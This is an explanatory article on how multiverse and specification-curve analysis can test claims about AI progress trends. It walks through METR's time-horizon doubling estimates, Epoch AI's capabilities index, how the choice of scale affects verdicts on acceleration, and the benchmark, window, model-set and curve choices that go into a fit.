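# Specification-curve and multiverse analysis of AI progress trends

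## What a multiverse analysis is and what an AI trend claim is made of

Multiverse analysis tests how much a statistical result depends on choices the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. Each combination is called a specification and yields one estimate. A specification curve plots these estimates in order of size, above a panel showing the choices behind each one. Social scientists developed both tools for questions such as whether the name on a CV affects an applicant's chances. People who measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem, because there is no single agreed way to measure AI systems and every measure leaves the analyst many choices.

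A well-known claim about the pace of AI comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that the length of task an AI system can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. This claim depends on five choices, and another analyst could have argued for a different option in each case.

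| Choice | Original choice | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (the tasks and how to score them) | 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning | SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects |
| Window (the release dates in the fit) | 2019 to early 2025 | 2024 onwards |
| Set of AI models | 12 releases at the frontier of their time | The same 12 plus 4 near-frontier releases |
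| Scale | Logarithm of the task length at 50% success | Logarithm of the task length at 80% success |
| Fitted curve | A straight line on the log scale, which means exponential growth | A line that bends at some date |

Two options for each of five choices make 2⁵ = 32 specifications, and three options each make 243. Different options can also give different results. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days in their headline fit, but when they used only AI models from 2024, they got 143 days on their own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

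### The garden of forking paths

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that an analyst with many ways to get a number can go wrong without cheating, though readers who hear there were 243 ways tend to suspect it. The paper writes the result of an analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the analyst's decisions, including which observations to drop, how to code them, and which comparison to test. An analyst who fixes φ before seeing the data runs an ordinary test. An analyst who fishes for a result runs the test under many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run a single test, T(y; φ(y)), choosing φ after looking at y, and would have chosen it differently if y had been different.

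In their invented example, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test with questions about either health care or the military. The hypothesis is that context affects the two parties differently. A pattern found only among men would fit the hypothesis, because men may be more ideological, but so would a pattern found only among women, because women may be more sensitive to context. A researcher who sees the pattern among men tests men, reports that result and has run only one analysis. But the reported error rate assumes that the researcher would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like, which is false.

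Suppose an analyst plots task length against release date and notices that the last few AI models lie above the trend line. Developers changed their training methods around then, so it seems sensible to fit a new trend starting at that date, and the new fit gives a shorter doubling time. If the same models had fallen below the line, the analyst might have concluded that the tasks had become a poor test of strong systems and moved to a harder benchmark. Either way, the analyst would publish one fit and have a good reason for choosing it.

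Gelman and Loken point out that multiple possible comparisons do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. AI systems have improved so much since 2019 that the improvement shows up in any choice of time window. Estimates of how fast they improve are more sensitive to such choices. Whether that rate has recently risen is more sensitive still, because the answer depends on a handful of recent releases.

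Researchers do not always choose their analyses in good faith. For *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019) interviewed researchers from nine published studies about the analyses they had tried and left out. Of the reasons they gave for running an alternative analysis, 45% amounted to looking for a better result, 30% to a planned analysis that had failed, and 16% to checking a conclusion they had already reached. The sample was small and made up mostly of junior researchers who had volunteered, so the percentages are weak evidence about science at large. Still, they suggest that fishing and innocent forking occur side by side, often within one project, and that a reader of the finished paper cannot tell them apart.

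### How fast false positives accumulate

A conventional significance test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect where none exists. If an analyst runs k independent tests and nothing is going on in any of them, the chance that all k come out clean is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^k.

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five independent tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An analyst who tested five unrelated benchmarks for a speed-up would have nearly a one-in-four chance of detecting at least one, even if progress had not sped up on any of them.

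That formula assumes the tests are independent. Five fits to the same dozen AI models, each with a slightly different start date, share most of their data points. If a lucky run of releases makes one fit significant, the others will probably be significant too, and if the first is not significant, the others probably won't be either. The extra tests therefore add little to the chance of a false positive. Five identical analyses have the same 5% error rate as one, and five overlapping ones have a rate somewhere between 5% and 23%. For the same reason, agreement among a thousand specifications that all use the same dozen AI models is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent confirmations.

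### From sensitivity analysis to the specification curve

In 1983, when regressions had become easy to run, the economist Edward Leamer raised the problem that economists could try many versions before publishing one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces extreme bounds analysis to him. This procedure examines how an estimate changes when the analyst is unsure which control variables belong in the regression. In its strict form, the analyst runs every possible combination of controls and accepts a relationship as robust only if it is statistically significant in all of them. This rule is harsh because one poorly chosen regression can disqualify a sound finding. The procedure also leaves out every choice other than the controls.

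Psychologists came to the subject through their field's replication crisis. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used computer simulations and two experiments to show how easily undisclosed flexibility produces significant results for effects that do not exist. The article introduced the phrase "researcher degrees of freedom", now the usual name for such flexibility. Combining four questionable practices raised the false-positive rate to about 60%, according to *False False Positive Psychology* (Replication Index, 2021), a commentary by a critic of the article. By the formula above, eighteen independent tests would produce about the same rate.

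The remedies psychologists first proposed were mostly disclosure and fixing the analysis in advance. With either, the reader still sees only one of the analyses that could reasonably have been run. Multiverse analysis, introduced in 2016, was an attempt to show the others. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* how Steegen and colleagues applied it to a disputed study of the menstrual cycle, relationship status and women's political preferences. Steegen's team identified the decisions in the study and reasonable alternatives to them, then reran the analysis under every combination. The supposed effect depended heavily on those decisions, especially on who counted as "single".

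*Specification Curve*, a 2015 working paper by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (final version 2020), added the sorted plot and a statistical test of the whole set of results. One of its worked examples uses a 2014 study in which Jung and colleagues reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than hurricanes with masculine names, supposedly because people find the feminine-named ones less threatening and take fewer precautions. The journal later published four critical letters, each proposing a different way to analyse the data.

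Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions in the original study. Jung and colleagues excluded the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, as outliers, but they could have excluded no storms, only Katrina, or some of the most destructive storms as well. They had raters score the femininity of each name from 1 to 11, but they could have sorted the names into male and female. They also had to choose which type of regression to use for the death counts and which control variables to include. Finally, the prediction was open to interpretation. The hypothesis implies that storms with female names cause more deaths overall, while Jung and colleagues tested whether the gap in deaths between female and male names widens as a storm's damage grows.

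Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one death fewer to twelve more, and most estimates had the sign that Jung and colleagues predicted. Only 37 of the 1,728 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 86 on average if every test kept to its nominal 5% error rate, so the 37 do not support the predicted effect. Almost any change to an arbitrary decision made the effect non-significant, including changes that kept the original set of storms, so readers did not have to settle the dispute with the letter-writers about outliers.

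Readers should be able to calculate the size of a grid from the list of choices, but for the hurricane study the published list doesn't match the reported total. The supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), *Specification curve analysis*, lists options that multiply to 864, exactly half the working paper's figure. The two documents are different versions, which may explain the difference.

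### The time horizon and its doubling time

A multiverse analysis of AI progress needs a measure of progress, and two measures dominate the discussion. One is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with 50% probability. Building this measure takes three steps.

The first is to time people. The task suite of Kwa and colleagues includes 66 items that take a professional between 1 and 30 seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 tasks take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven research-engineering problems count as eight hours each. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made over 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timings.

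Next, each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. AI models do worse on tasks that take people longer, so a falling S-shaped curve, the logistic, describes the success rate:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

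The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release date:

ln h = a + b · (release date).

A straight line in ln h is exponential growth in h. After a time T the horizon has grown by a factor e^(bT), and setting this factor to 2 gives

doubling time = ln 2 / b.

The formula requires natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is one divided by the slope, and confusing the two is an easy mistake that causes an error of about 30%. Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days corresponds to a slope of 1.22 per year, or growth by a factor of 3.4 each year.

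The doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, or growth of 4.6-fold to 2.9-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and refitting the trend each time. They trust the slope more than any single horizon because an easy draw of tasks raises every AI model's horizon together and changes the slope little. But every resample uses the same time window, set of AI models, scale and curve shape. The interval therefore reflects how the result might vary with other draws of similar tasks. It was not meant to cover the uncertainty that comes from analysts' choices, such as starting in 2024 or fitting a trend with a bend, which a multiverse analysis measures.

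### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, pools existing benchmarks instead of using human timings. Benchmarks quickly become too easy, so today's AI models all score nearly full marks on a test that separated the models of 2020. Those older models would all have scored zero on a test hard enough for today's. To compare older and newer models, the ECI places models and benchmarks on one common scale.

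Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They suppose that each AI model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The score levels off near 100% for models far above that point and near zero for models far below it. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the observed scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Two AI models that were tested on different benchmarks are still linked through other models that were tested on both, which reduces the effect of the gaps. To keep these links strong, Ho and colleagues dropped every AI model with scores on three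 benchmarks or fewer.

The equation does not fix the scale of C and D, because predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you double every α and halve every C and D. Ho and colleagues set the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. The published ECI applies the same approach to continuously updated data but uses different units, so its numbers are very different from these.

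Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for each AI model is a strong simplification. Anthropic's Claude models do better on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A laboratory that concentrates on programming will therefore rise faster on an index that includes many programming benchmarks. Analysts who pool benchmarks still have to choose which ones to include.

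The zero point of this capability scale is a convention, so doubling a score has no meaning. Ho and colleagues instead report a yearly gain of 0.55 units (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) for AI models that set a record at release. To get a doubling time, they convert capability into time horizons, using AI models that have both measurements. The best-fitting conversion is horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), which accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon. The log horizon therefore rises by 3.69 × 0.55, or 2.03, per year, and the doubling time is ln 2 / 2.03 = 0.34 years, or about four months. This matches a footnote in the paper, though the main text gives around five months. The interval on the yearly gain alone implies a range of 3.4 to 5 months.

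So one research group uses human timings and gets seven months, while another pools benchmarks, converts the result using the first group's horizons, and gets four. Neither has made an obvious mistake. They use different benchmarks and include different AI models, and the conversion involves a further choice. We can't tell from the two headline figures alone how much each difference contributes to the gap.

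### Multiverse analysis in machine learning

Bell and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis to machine learning in 2022, to settle conflicting claims about training methods rather than to study progress trends. Their framework requires a search space, which holds all the reasonable choices, and an evaluation function, which gives the quantity of interest for each. Each specification is a complete training run, and some choices, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts a network), vary continuously, so running every specification is not feasible. They therefore train a network at a sample of points, fit a smooth statistical surface through the results, and use that surface to decide where another run would most reduce the remaining uncertainty.

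Bell and colleagues first examined a dispute over two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. Earlier work had claimed that stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the older procedure, beats the popular Adam. Two replications had found settings at which that advantage disappears, and had attributed this to a minor parameter of Adam's. Bell and colleagues sampled 96 settings for one image-recognition network and found that the older procedure did better over a broad range of learning rates, while Adam did better at low ones. Each side had therefore reported a real result for the settings it tested. The learning rate explained nearly all of the variation, and the minor parameter had almost no effect.

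In the second case they asked whether networks generalise worse when trained on larger batches of examples. On two image datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, which would reconcile many conflicting findings. The evidence is weaker than in the first case, because 124 of the 224 training runs failed to converge or to fit their training data well enough to count, and the formal comparison favoured an interaction between batch size and learning rate by less than two to one.

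Trend analysis takes much less computation. The scores already exist, and Ho and colleagues can fit the complete capability scale in several seconds at most, so a grid as large as the hurricane one would finish within a few hours on an ordinary computer. Even so, nobody appears to have published a full multiverse of an AI progress trend. Analysts have run only partial grids and sensitivity checks, varying a few choices or changing one at a time. For instance, Kwa and colleagues tried other task weightings and regression methods and found that the slope barely changed, and Ho and colleagues got similar results when they changed the minimum number of benchmarks per AI model.

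Such checks are useful, but with two options for each of the five choices, changing one at a time reaches only 6 of the 32 specifications. It also cannot detect a choice that matters only in combination with another. In the hurricane data, for example, negative estimates appeared only under a particular combination, which included a logarithmic measure of damage and a different type of regression from the original. An analyst who changed one choice at a time would have missed them.

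## Fixing the quantity and the scale before comparing results

An analyst can compare the results of a grid only if every specification estimates the same quantity. In the hurricane study, the regressions differed in type and in how they measured damage, but each produced a count of extra deaths. Claims about AI are rarely tied to such a clear quantity. "AI progress is accelerating" doesn't include one, and "AI capabilities double every four months" gives a rate without specifying what doubles. People misread even well-defined measures. METR (2026) has had to point out that a time horizon of two hours is an amount of human labour that an AI model can replace, not the time it can work alone.

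### Growth rates, acceleration ratios and threshold dates

The simplest quantity to estimate is a growth rate, the change in a measure per year. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem step by step before answering) appeared in September 2024. A doubling time expresses the same kind of information. Either can test a claim about how fast AI improved over a stated period, but not a claim that the pace changed, because each gives a single rate for the whole period.

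To compare results, the analyst needs an acceleration ratio, which is the growth rate after some date divided by the rate before it. A ratio of 1 means steady progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the ECI rose 90% faster from April 2024, a ratio of 1.9, and that METR's time horizon rose 40% faster from October 2024, a ratio of 1.4. The ratio doesn't measure speed, since a measure that goes from 1 point a year to 1.9 has the same ratio as one that goes from 10 to 19.

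A claim that AI will manage month-long projects by a certain year concerns a threshold date. If the horizon is h₀ at date t₀ and its natural logarithm rises by b a year, it reaches a level H at

t₀ + (ln H − ln h₀) / b.

Reaching a horizon 64 times today's takes six doublings, or 42 months at seven months per doubling and 24 months at four. Such a forecast depends on the starting level, the growth rate and the curve continuing to hold, and an error in any of them moves the date. Thresholds that AI models have already passed are much easier to date. The first model to get more than half of a test right is the same whether the analyst records accuracy, failure rate or the odds of success.

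Changing a scale's units changes growth rates but mostly leaves acceleration ratios the same. Epoch AI fixed the ECI scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had put them 40 points apart instead of 20, every yearly gain would be twice as large. Its guide to the index therefore calls absolute slopes meaningless and treats only changes in slope as informative. Replacing a score y with a + k·y multiplies the slopes before and after the date by the same k, which cancels in their ratio, so changing the zero or the unit doesn't affect the acceleration ratio. A nonlinear change to the scale can still alter it.

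### How the scale decides whether progress is accelerating

Suppose the best AI model's accuracy on a benchmark goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% in successive years.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Failure rate | Odds of success | Gain in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | | 50% | 1 | |
| 2 | 75% | 25 | 25% | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5 | 12.5% | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 93.75% | 6.25 | 6.25% | 15 | 8 |

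Progress is slowing when accuracy is measured in percentage points, because each year's gain is half the one before. It is constant on a logarithmic scale of failures, because the failure rate halves every year. It is accelerating when measured by the odds (successes per failure), which rise by 2, then 4, then 8. The ratio of the last year's gain to the first year's is 0.25 for accuracy, 1 for the logarithm of the failure rate and 4 for the odds. All three descriptions of these noise-free data are correct.

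The general rule comes from calculus. If z = g(y) is the new scale, then

z″ = g′(y) · y″ + g″(y) · (y′)²,

where one prime means a rate of change and two primes mean the rate at which that rate changes. For a scale that preserves the ranking of AI models, g′ is positive, so the first term has the same sign as the original acceleration. The second comes from the bend in the scale, and it grows with the square of the speed of progress. Fast progress therefore makes the verdict on acceleration more sensitive to the choice of scale. The verdict that AI is improving is safe, because z′ always has the same sign as y′.

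The ECI and METR's time horizon are both based on the logistic curve, which works with the logarithm of the odds. In the example, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.10, 1.95 and 2.71, so the gains shrink from 1.10 to 0.76. An analyst who built an ECI-style index from this one benchmark would report a mild slowdown.

To say which description is right, the analyst would need an interval scale (degrees Celsius are the usual example), on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of improvement. An ordinal scale only ranks things, while a ratio scale has both equal steps and a true zero, which gives phrases such as "twice as capable" a meaning. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI has no interval scale. Benchmark scores rank AI models reasonably well. But the people who build a benchmark choose how many easy and hard problems to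 include, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this choice stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. Ten points gained early may therefore represent more or less improvement than ten points gained late.

Epoch AI's guide says that the ECI is linear in theory, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps follow from assuming a logistic curve, and that other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark data just as well. He accepts that a different curve would leave the broad trend of the index much the same. The choice of curve is therefore less of a concern for a claim that AI models have improved a great deal since 2023 than for an acceleration ratio, which compares slopes on either side of a date and can depend on a few closely spaced AI models.

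Lewis also observes that the nearly straight line of the ECI and the steep upward curve of METR's time horizon are essentially the same chart with different vertical axes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 719. In minutes, that increase was larger than all previous progress combined, while on a log scale it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis thinks the log scale is closer to what people mean by capability, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. He concedes that someone who cares about labour, which employers pay for by the hour, could defend using plain minutes.

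An exponentially growing time horizon always accelerates when measured in minutes, so a claim of acceleration is interesting only if the doubling time has fallen. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of the horizon. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* also uses the log scale, describing a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to about 3.5 as "twice as fast in log space". The same change raises yearly percentage growth from about 230% to about 980%, which could be described as more than four times as fast.

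### What a tenfold rise in time horizon means

Time horizons seem to avoid part of the problem, because a minute is a real unit. But putting them on a log scale treats every tenfold rise as the same amount of progress, an assumption that needs evidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested it in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They started from METR's logistic curve, written as a straight line in log-odds and with the same steepness β for every AI model:

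log-odds = α_j − β · log₂ t.

Here α_j is the ability of AI model j and t is the human time. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) that they constrained never to decrease. The spline converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for all 26 AI models. If every doubling of human time made a task harder by the same amount, f would be a straight line.

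A fuller version also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the spline, let related tasks resemble one another, and accounted for repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, the straight-line fit would predict that an AI model's attempts at a given task all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. This actually happened 83% of the time, so a tenth attempt at a task adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

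The spline was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks of 25 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of 3 minutes. The 50% horizon h is the value at which f(log₂ h) equals α_j/β, so where f is flat, a small gain in ability raises h a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that difficulty rises by 0.2 units between 3 and 30 minutes and by 1 unit between 30 minutes and 5 hours. If an AI developer's models improved by one unit a year, their horizon would rise from 3 to 30 minutes in about ten weeks, then take a year to reach 5 hours. Growth in the horizon would appear to slow fivefold while ability rose steadily.

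To check that the bend was more than a better fit to old data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group using curves fitted to the other four. They used four scoring rules, two measuring the accuracy of predicted success rates overall and two measuring accuracy around the 50% and 80% horizons. Combined with three ways of weighting the tasks, this gave 12 comparisons, and both spline versions had better average scores than the straight line in all of them. The 12 comparisons reuse the same predictions, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent comparisons would. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for a flat stretch in this set of tasks is therefore stronger than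 the evidence for any one AI model's corrected horizon. The flat stretch may not extend to 2-to-30-minute work in general, because Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR's tasks are representative.

Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed. Their fits don't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume the trend that appears in the estimates. When they rescaled the abilities α_j from their fuller version, the results matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good chart of ability with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in the middle. An analyst who wants evenly spaced steps of ability can keep METR's numbers but stop reading them as minutes. Getting accurate minutes requires correcting the numbers, after which equal multiples no longer mean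 equal gains in ability. The tasks run out at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect the conversion between ability and minutes to stay straight beyond that.

### Success rates as an alternative to task length

Outside software, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, across the whole range of task lengths. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI output on about 6,600 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People experienced in the occupation estimated how long each task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without edits. The title refers to two ways automation might arrive. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length, while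 in a rising tide, success rates increase gradually at every length.

The results fit a rising tide, with success falling only gradually as tasks got longer. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, or about 6.6 percentage points at the average success rate of 60%. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the same tenfold increase lowers the log-odds by 1.08. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that those estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference between the two slopes. They think the kind of work is the more likely reason, since METR's software tasks mostly have definite right answers.

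Their estimate of speed comes from a fit to frontier AI models:

log-odds = α + δ · R + β · log₁₀ T,

where R is the release date in years and T is the task's length. The fit gave δ = 0.411 and β = −0.308. After a year, AI models have the same success rate on tasks whose log₁₀ T is larger by δ/|β|, so the doubling time is

log₁₀ 2 · |β| / δ = 0.226 years,

or 2.7 months. That is near the fast end of existing estimates, such as the 70 days or so that Kwa and colleagues got on SWE-bench Verified. Yet in the same fit the failure rate takes between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve, and the success rate rises by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

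The doubling time is short mainly because β is small. With the slope from Kwa and colleagues' data and the same yearly gain in log-odds, the formula gives nine and a half months. As the curve flattens, the doubling time approaches zero even if AI hardly improves, because when success barely depends on task length, a small improvement produces a huge increase in the time horizon. In 11 of the 22 occupation groups the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in five of those the estimate was positive, which makes a time horizon meaningless. Mertens and colleagues therefore preferred to measure speed by the change in success rates. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's tasks causes the same problem over a shorter range.

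Their choice removes the dependence on slope but leaves the dependence on scale. If the log-odds rise by a constant δ each year, the success rate p rises by δ · p · (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 100%. The failure rate halves every ln 2 / (δp) years, which is 2.8 years where AI succeeds 61% of the time and 2.2 years where it succeeds 77% of the time. So once success passes 50%, a steady trend in log-odds looks like a slowdown if measured in percentage points of success, but like a speed-up if measured by how quickly the failure rate halves.

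### One grid or several

Each of these scales is defensible, so a thorough analyst might put them all in one grid. With the four accuracy scores from the invented benchmark, the specification curve would run from a ratio of 0.25 to 4, with a median of 1. Adding the log-odds, which give 0.69, would lower the median to about 0.85. Neither the spread nor the shift in the median is evidence about AI. The spread reflects how much the scales differ in curvature, and the median depends on how many scales of each kind the analyst includes. The objection that such a grid mixes different questions is correct.

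It is better to run a separate grid for each scale and print the grids side by side than to report only one scale, because an analyst hoping for acceleration could pick odds. Within each grid, the benchmark, window, set of AI models and curve all vary. If nearly all the ratios exceed 1 in every grid, the claim of acceleration doesn't depend on scale. If they exceed 1 only for odds, the analyst should claim acceleration only on that scale. Readers can then use the grid that fits their purpose. For example, an office that must find and fix every bad answer would look at failure rates.

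Another way is to convert every result to a common quantity, as the hurricane study did with deaths. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the ECI launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. But the conversion rate is an estimate, and the doubling time would be 3.4 months at 4 points per doubling and 5.1 months at 6, so the grid should include different conversion rates. Converting success rates on office work into task lengths would be a poor idea, for the reason Mertens and colleagues give.

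A fixed conversion rate also cannot explain why two acceleration ratios differ, because it cancels out of the ratio like any other change of unit. Epoch AI's ratios of 1.9 for the ECI and 1.4 for the log horizon must differ for another reason, such as different break dates, AI models or benchmarks, or a conversion rate that is not constant.

Some options can share a grid even though they look like different quantities. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h · (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the AI model's success curve. If β is the same for all AI models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both have the same doubling time. A grid of doubling times can therefore include both, and comparing them helps show whether β has drifted. But an analyst estimating when the horizon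 will reach a month should keep them apart, because the 80% horizon will reach it later.

Changing the tasks in a benchmark can change the quantity it measures, even when the quantity keeps the same name. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, probably with a slightly different mix of difficulty, and METR accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better test. If analysts treated every such change as creating a new quantity, they could never vary the benchmark within a grid, but if they ignored these changes, they could pool software engineering with office work. The wording of the claim being tested determines which task sets belong in the grid. Both of METR's task sets can test a claim about AI on software tasks in general, but only the newer one can test a claim about the horizons METR now publishes.

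## Listing the choices and deciding which are defensible

Once the wording of a claim has established which quantity to estimate, the analyst can list the ways of estimating it that a competent critic would accept. Each estimate requires choosing a benchmark, window, set of AI models, scale and curve. The choice of benchmark often determines several of the others, even though the five look independent in a table.

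### Five choices and how they depend on one another

An analyst can measure progress with a single benchmark, a time horizon or a pooled index such as the ECI. A single benchmark is the easiest to understand and check, but is informative for only a few years. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 AI models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had one. Of the 39 models, 77% had scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 21% had scores on SWE-bench Verified. Developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and new benchmarks lack scores for old models. Choosing SWE-bench Verified therefore also limits the analysis to a short period and a small set of models.

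A pooled index avoids this, and combining several imperfect measures usually produces a better one. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, a methods paper for psychologists, give an example with four measures that each correlate 0.60 with what they are meant to measure. The sum of all four correlates 0.83 with it. If two of the four are worthless, the sum correlates only 0.55, which is worse than either good measure alone.

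Which benchmarks an index includes may matter most for recent years, because scores on different benchmarks may be becoming less correlated. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer found that one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight AI models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish that the correlation is weakening.

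Starting the window early uses the most data. A later start suits a claim about the current pace, because developers no longer build AI models the way they built GPT-2. The start date should be based on something other than the scores, since choosing a date because the line bends there reintroduces the garden of forking paths. Krakauer divides the period by changes in how developers build AI models, with new phases starting in March 2023, April 2024 and September 2024, and any of these could serve as a start date. These dates still involve some hindsight, because people remember the innovations that worked. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated once the best scores pass 90%, so the window for a fit to a single benchmark should end at about that point.

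A fit to all AI models describes the typical release. If developers publish a dozen small, cheap models in one year, the trend drops even while the best models keep improving. Record-setting models suit a claim about the best AI available, but the list of them differs between benchmarks, and a model that sets a record by luck stays on the list permanently. They are also scarce, with only 7 to 10 points on each of the five benchmarks where Krakauer traced the record over time. One developer's main releases are more alike in purpose and testing, but their trend follows that company's priorities.

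The benchmark limits the choice of scale. An analyst who wants a doubling time needs the logarithm of the time horizon. The ECI has no true zero, so its logarithm isn't meaningful. Log-odds work for percentage scores but become infinite at 0% and 100%.

What each curve means depends on the scale, since a straight line on a log scale is exponential growth. A broken line is reasonable if developers changed their methods at a known date. A superexponential curve, on which the doubling time keeps shrinking, is reasonable if AI is speeding up AI research. Any score with a maximum must eventually follow a saturating curve.

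The data may not be enough to tell these shapes apart. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the logistic and the lopsided Gompertz, to the record scores on five benchmarks. He compared the fits by AIC, which rises with the size of the misfit and the number of fitted parameters, so lower is better. The logistic had the lowest AIC on MMLU and the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, the Gompertz on the programming benchmark HumanEval, and the straight line on two mathematics benchmarks. But on three of the five, the line and the better S-curve differed by no more than 2.3 AIC points, which is close to a tie.

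| Choice | Option | Case for it | Condition or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | One benchmark | Clear meaning, easy to check | Informative for a few years only |
| | Time horizon | Covers many years in familiar units | Needs tasks long enough for the newest AI models |
| | Pooled index | Covers many years and skills | Depends on which benchmarks it includes |
| Window start | Earliest data | Most data points | Assumes one trend throughout |
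| | Date of an outside event | Reflects current methods | Leaves few points, so few curves are possible |
| Window end | Latest release | Up to date | Newest scores may lie at the edge of the test |
| | Last release before saturation | Every score is informative | Leaves out the newest AI models |
| AI models | All | Most data, typical release | Shifts with the number of small models |
| | Record-setting | Best available AI | Few points, and a new list for each benchmark |
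| | One developer's main releases | Similar products and testing | Reflects one company's priorities |
| Scale | Raw | Simple, suits the ECI | Percentages flatten near 100% |
| | Logarithm | Gives doubling times | Needs a true zero |
| | Log-odds | Spreads out scores near 0% and 100% | Fails at exactly 0% or 100% |
| Curve | Straight line | Fewest fitted numbers | Misses any change of pace |
| | Broken line | Allows a change of pace | Needs enough releases on both sides |
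| | Superexponential | Allows steadily faster growth | Very sensitive to the last few points |
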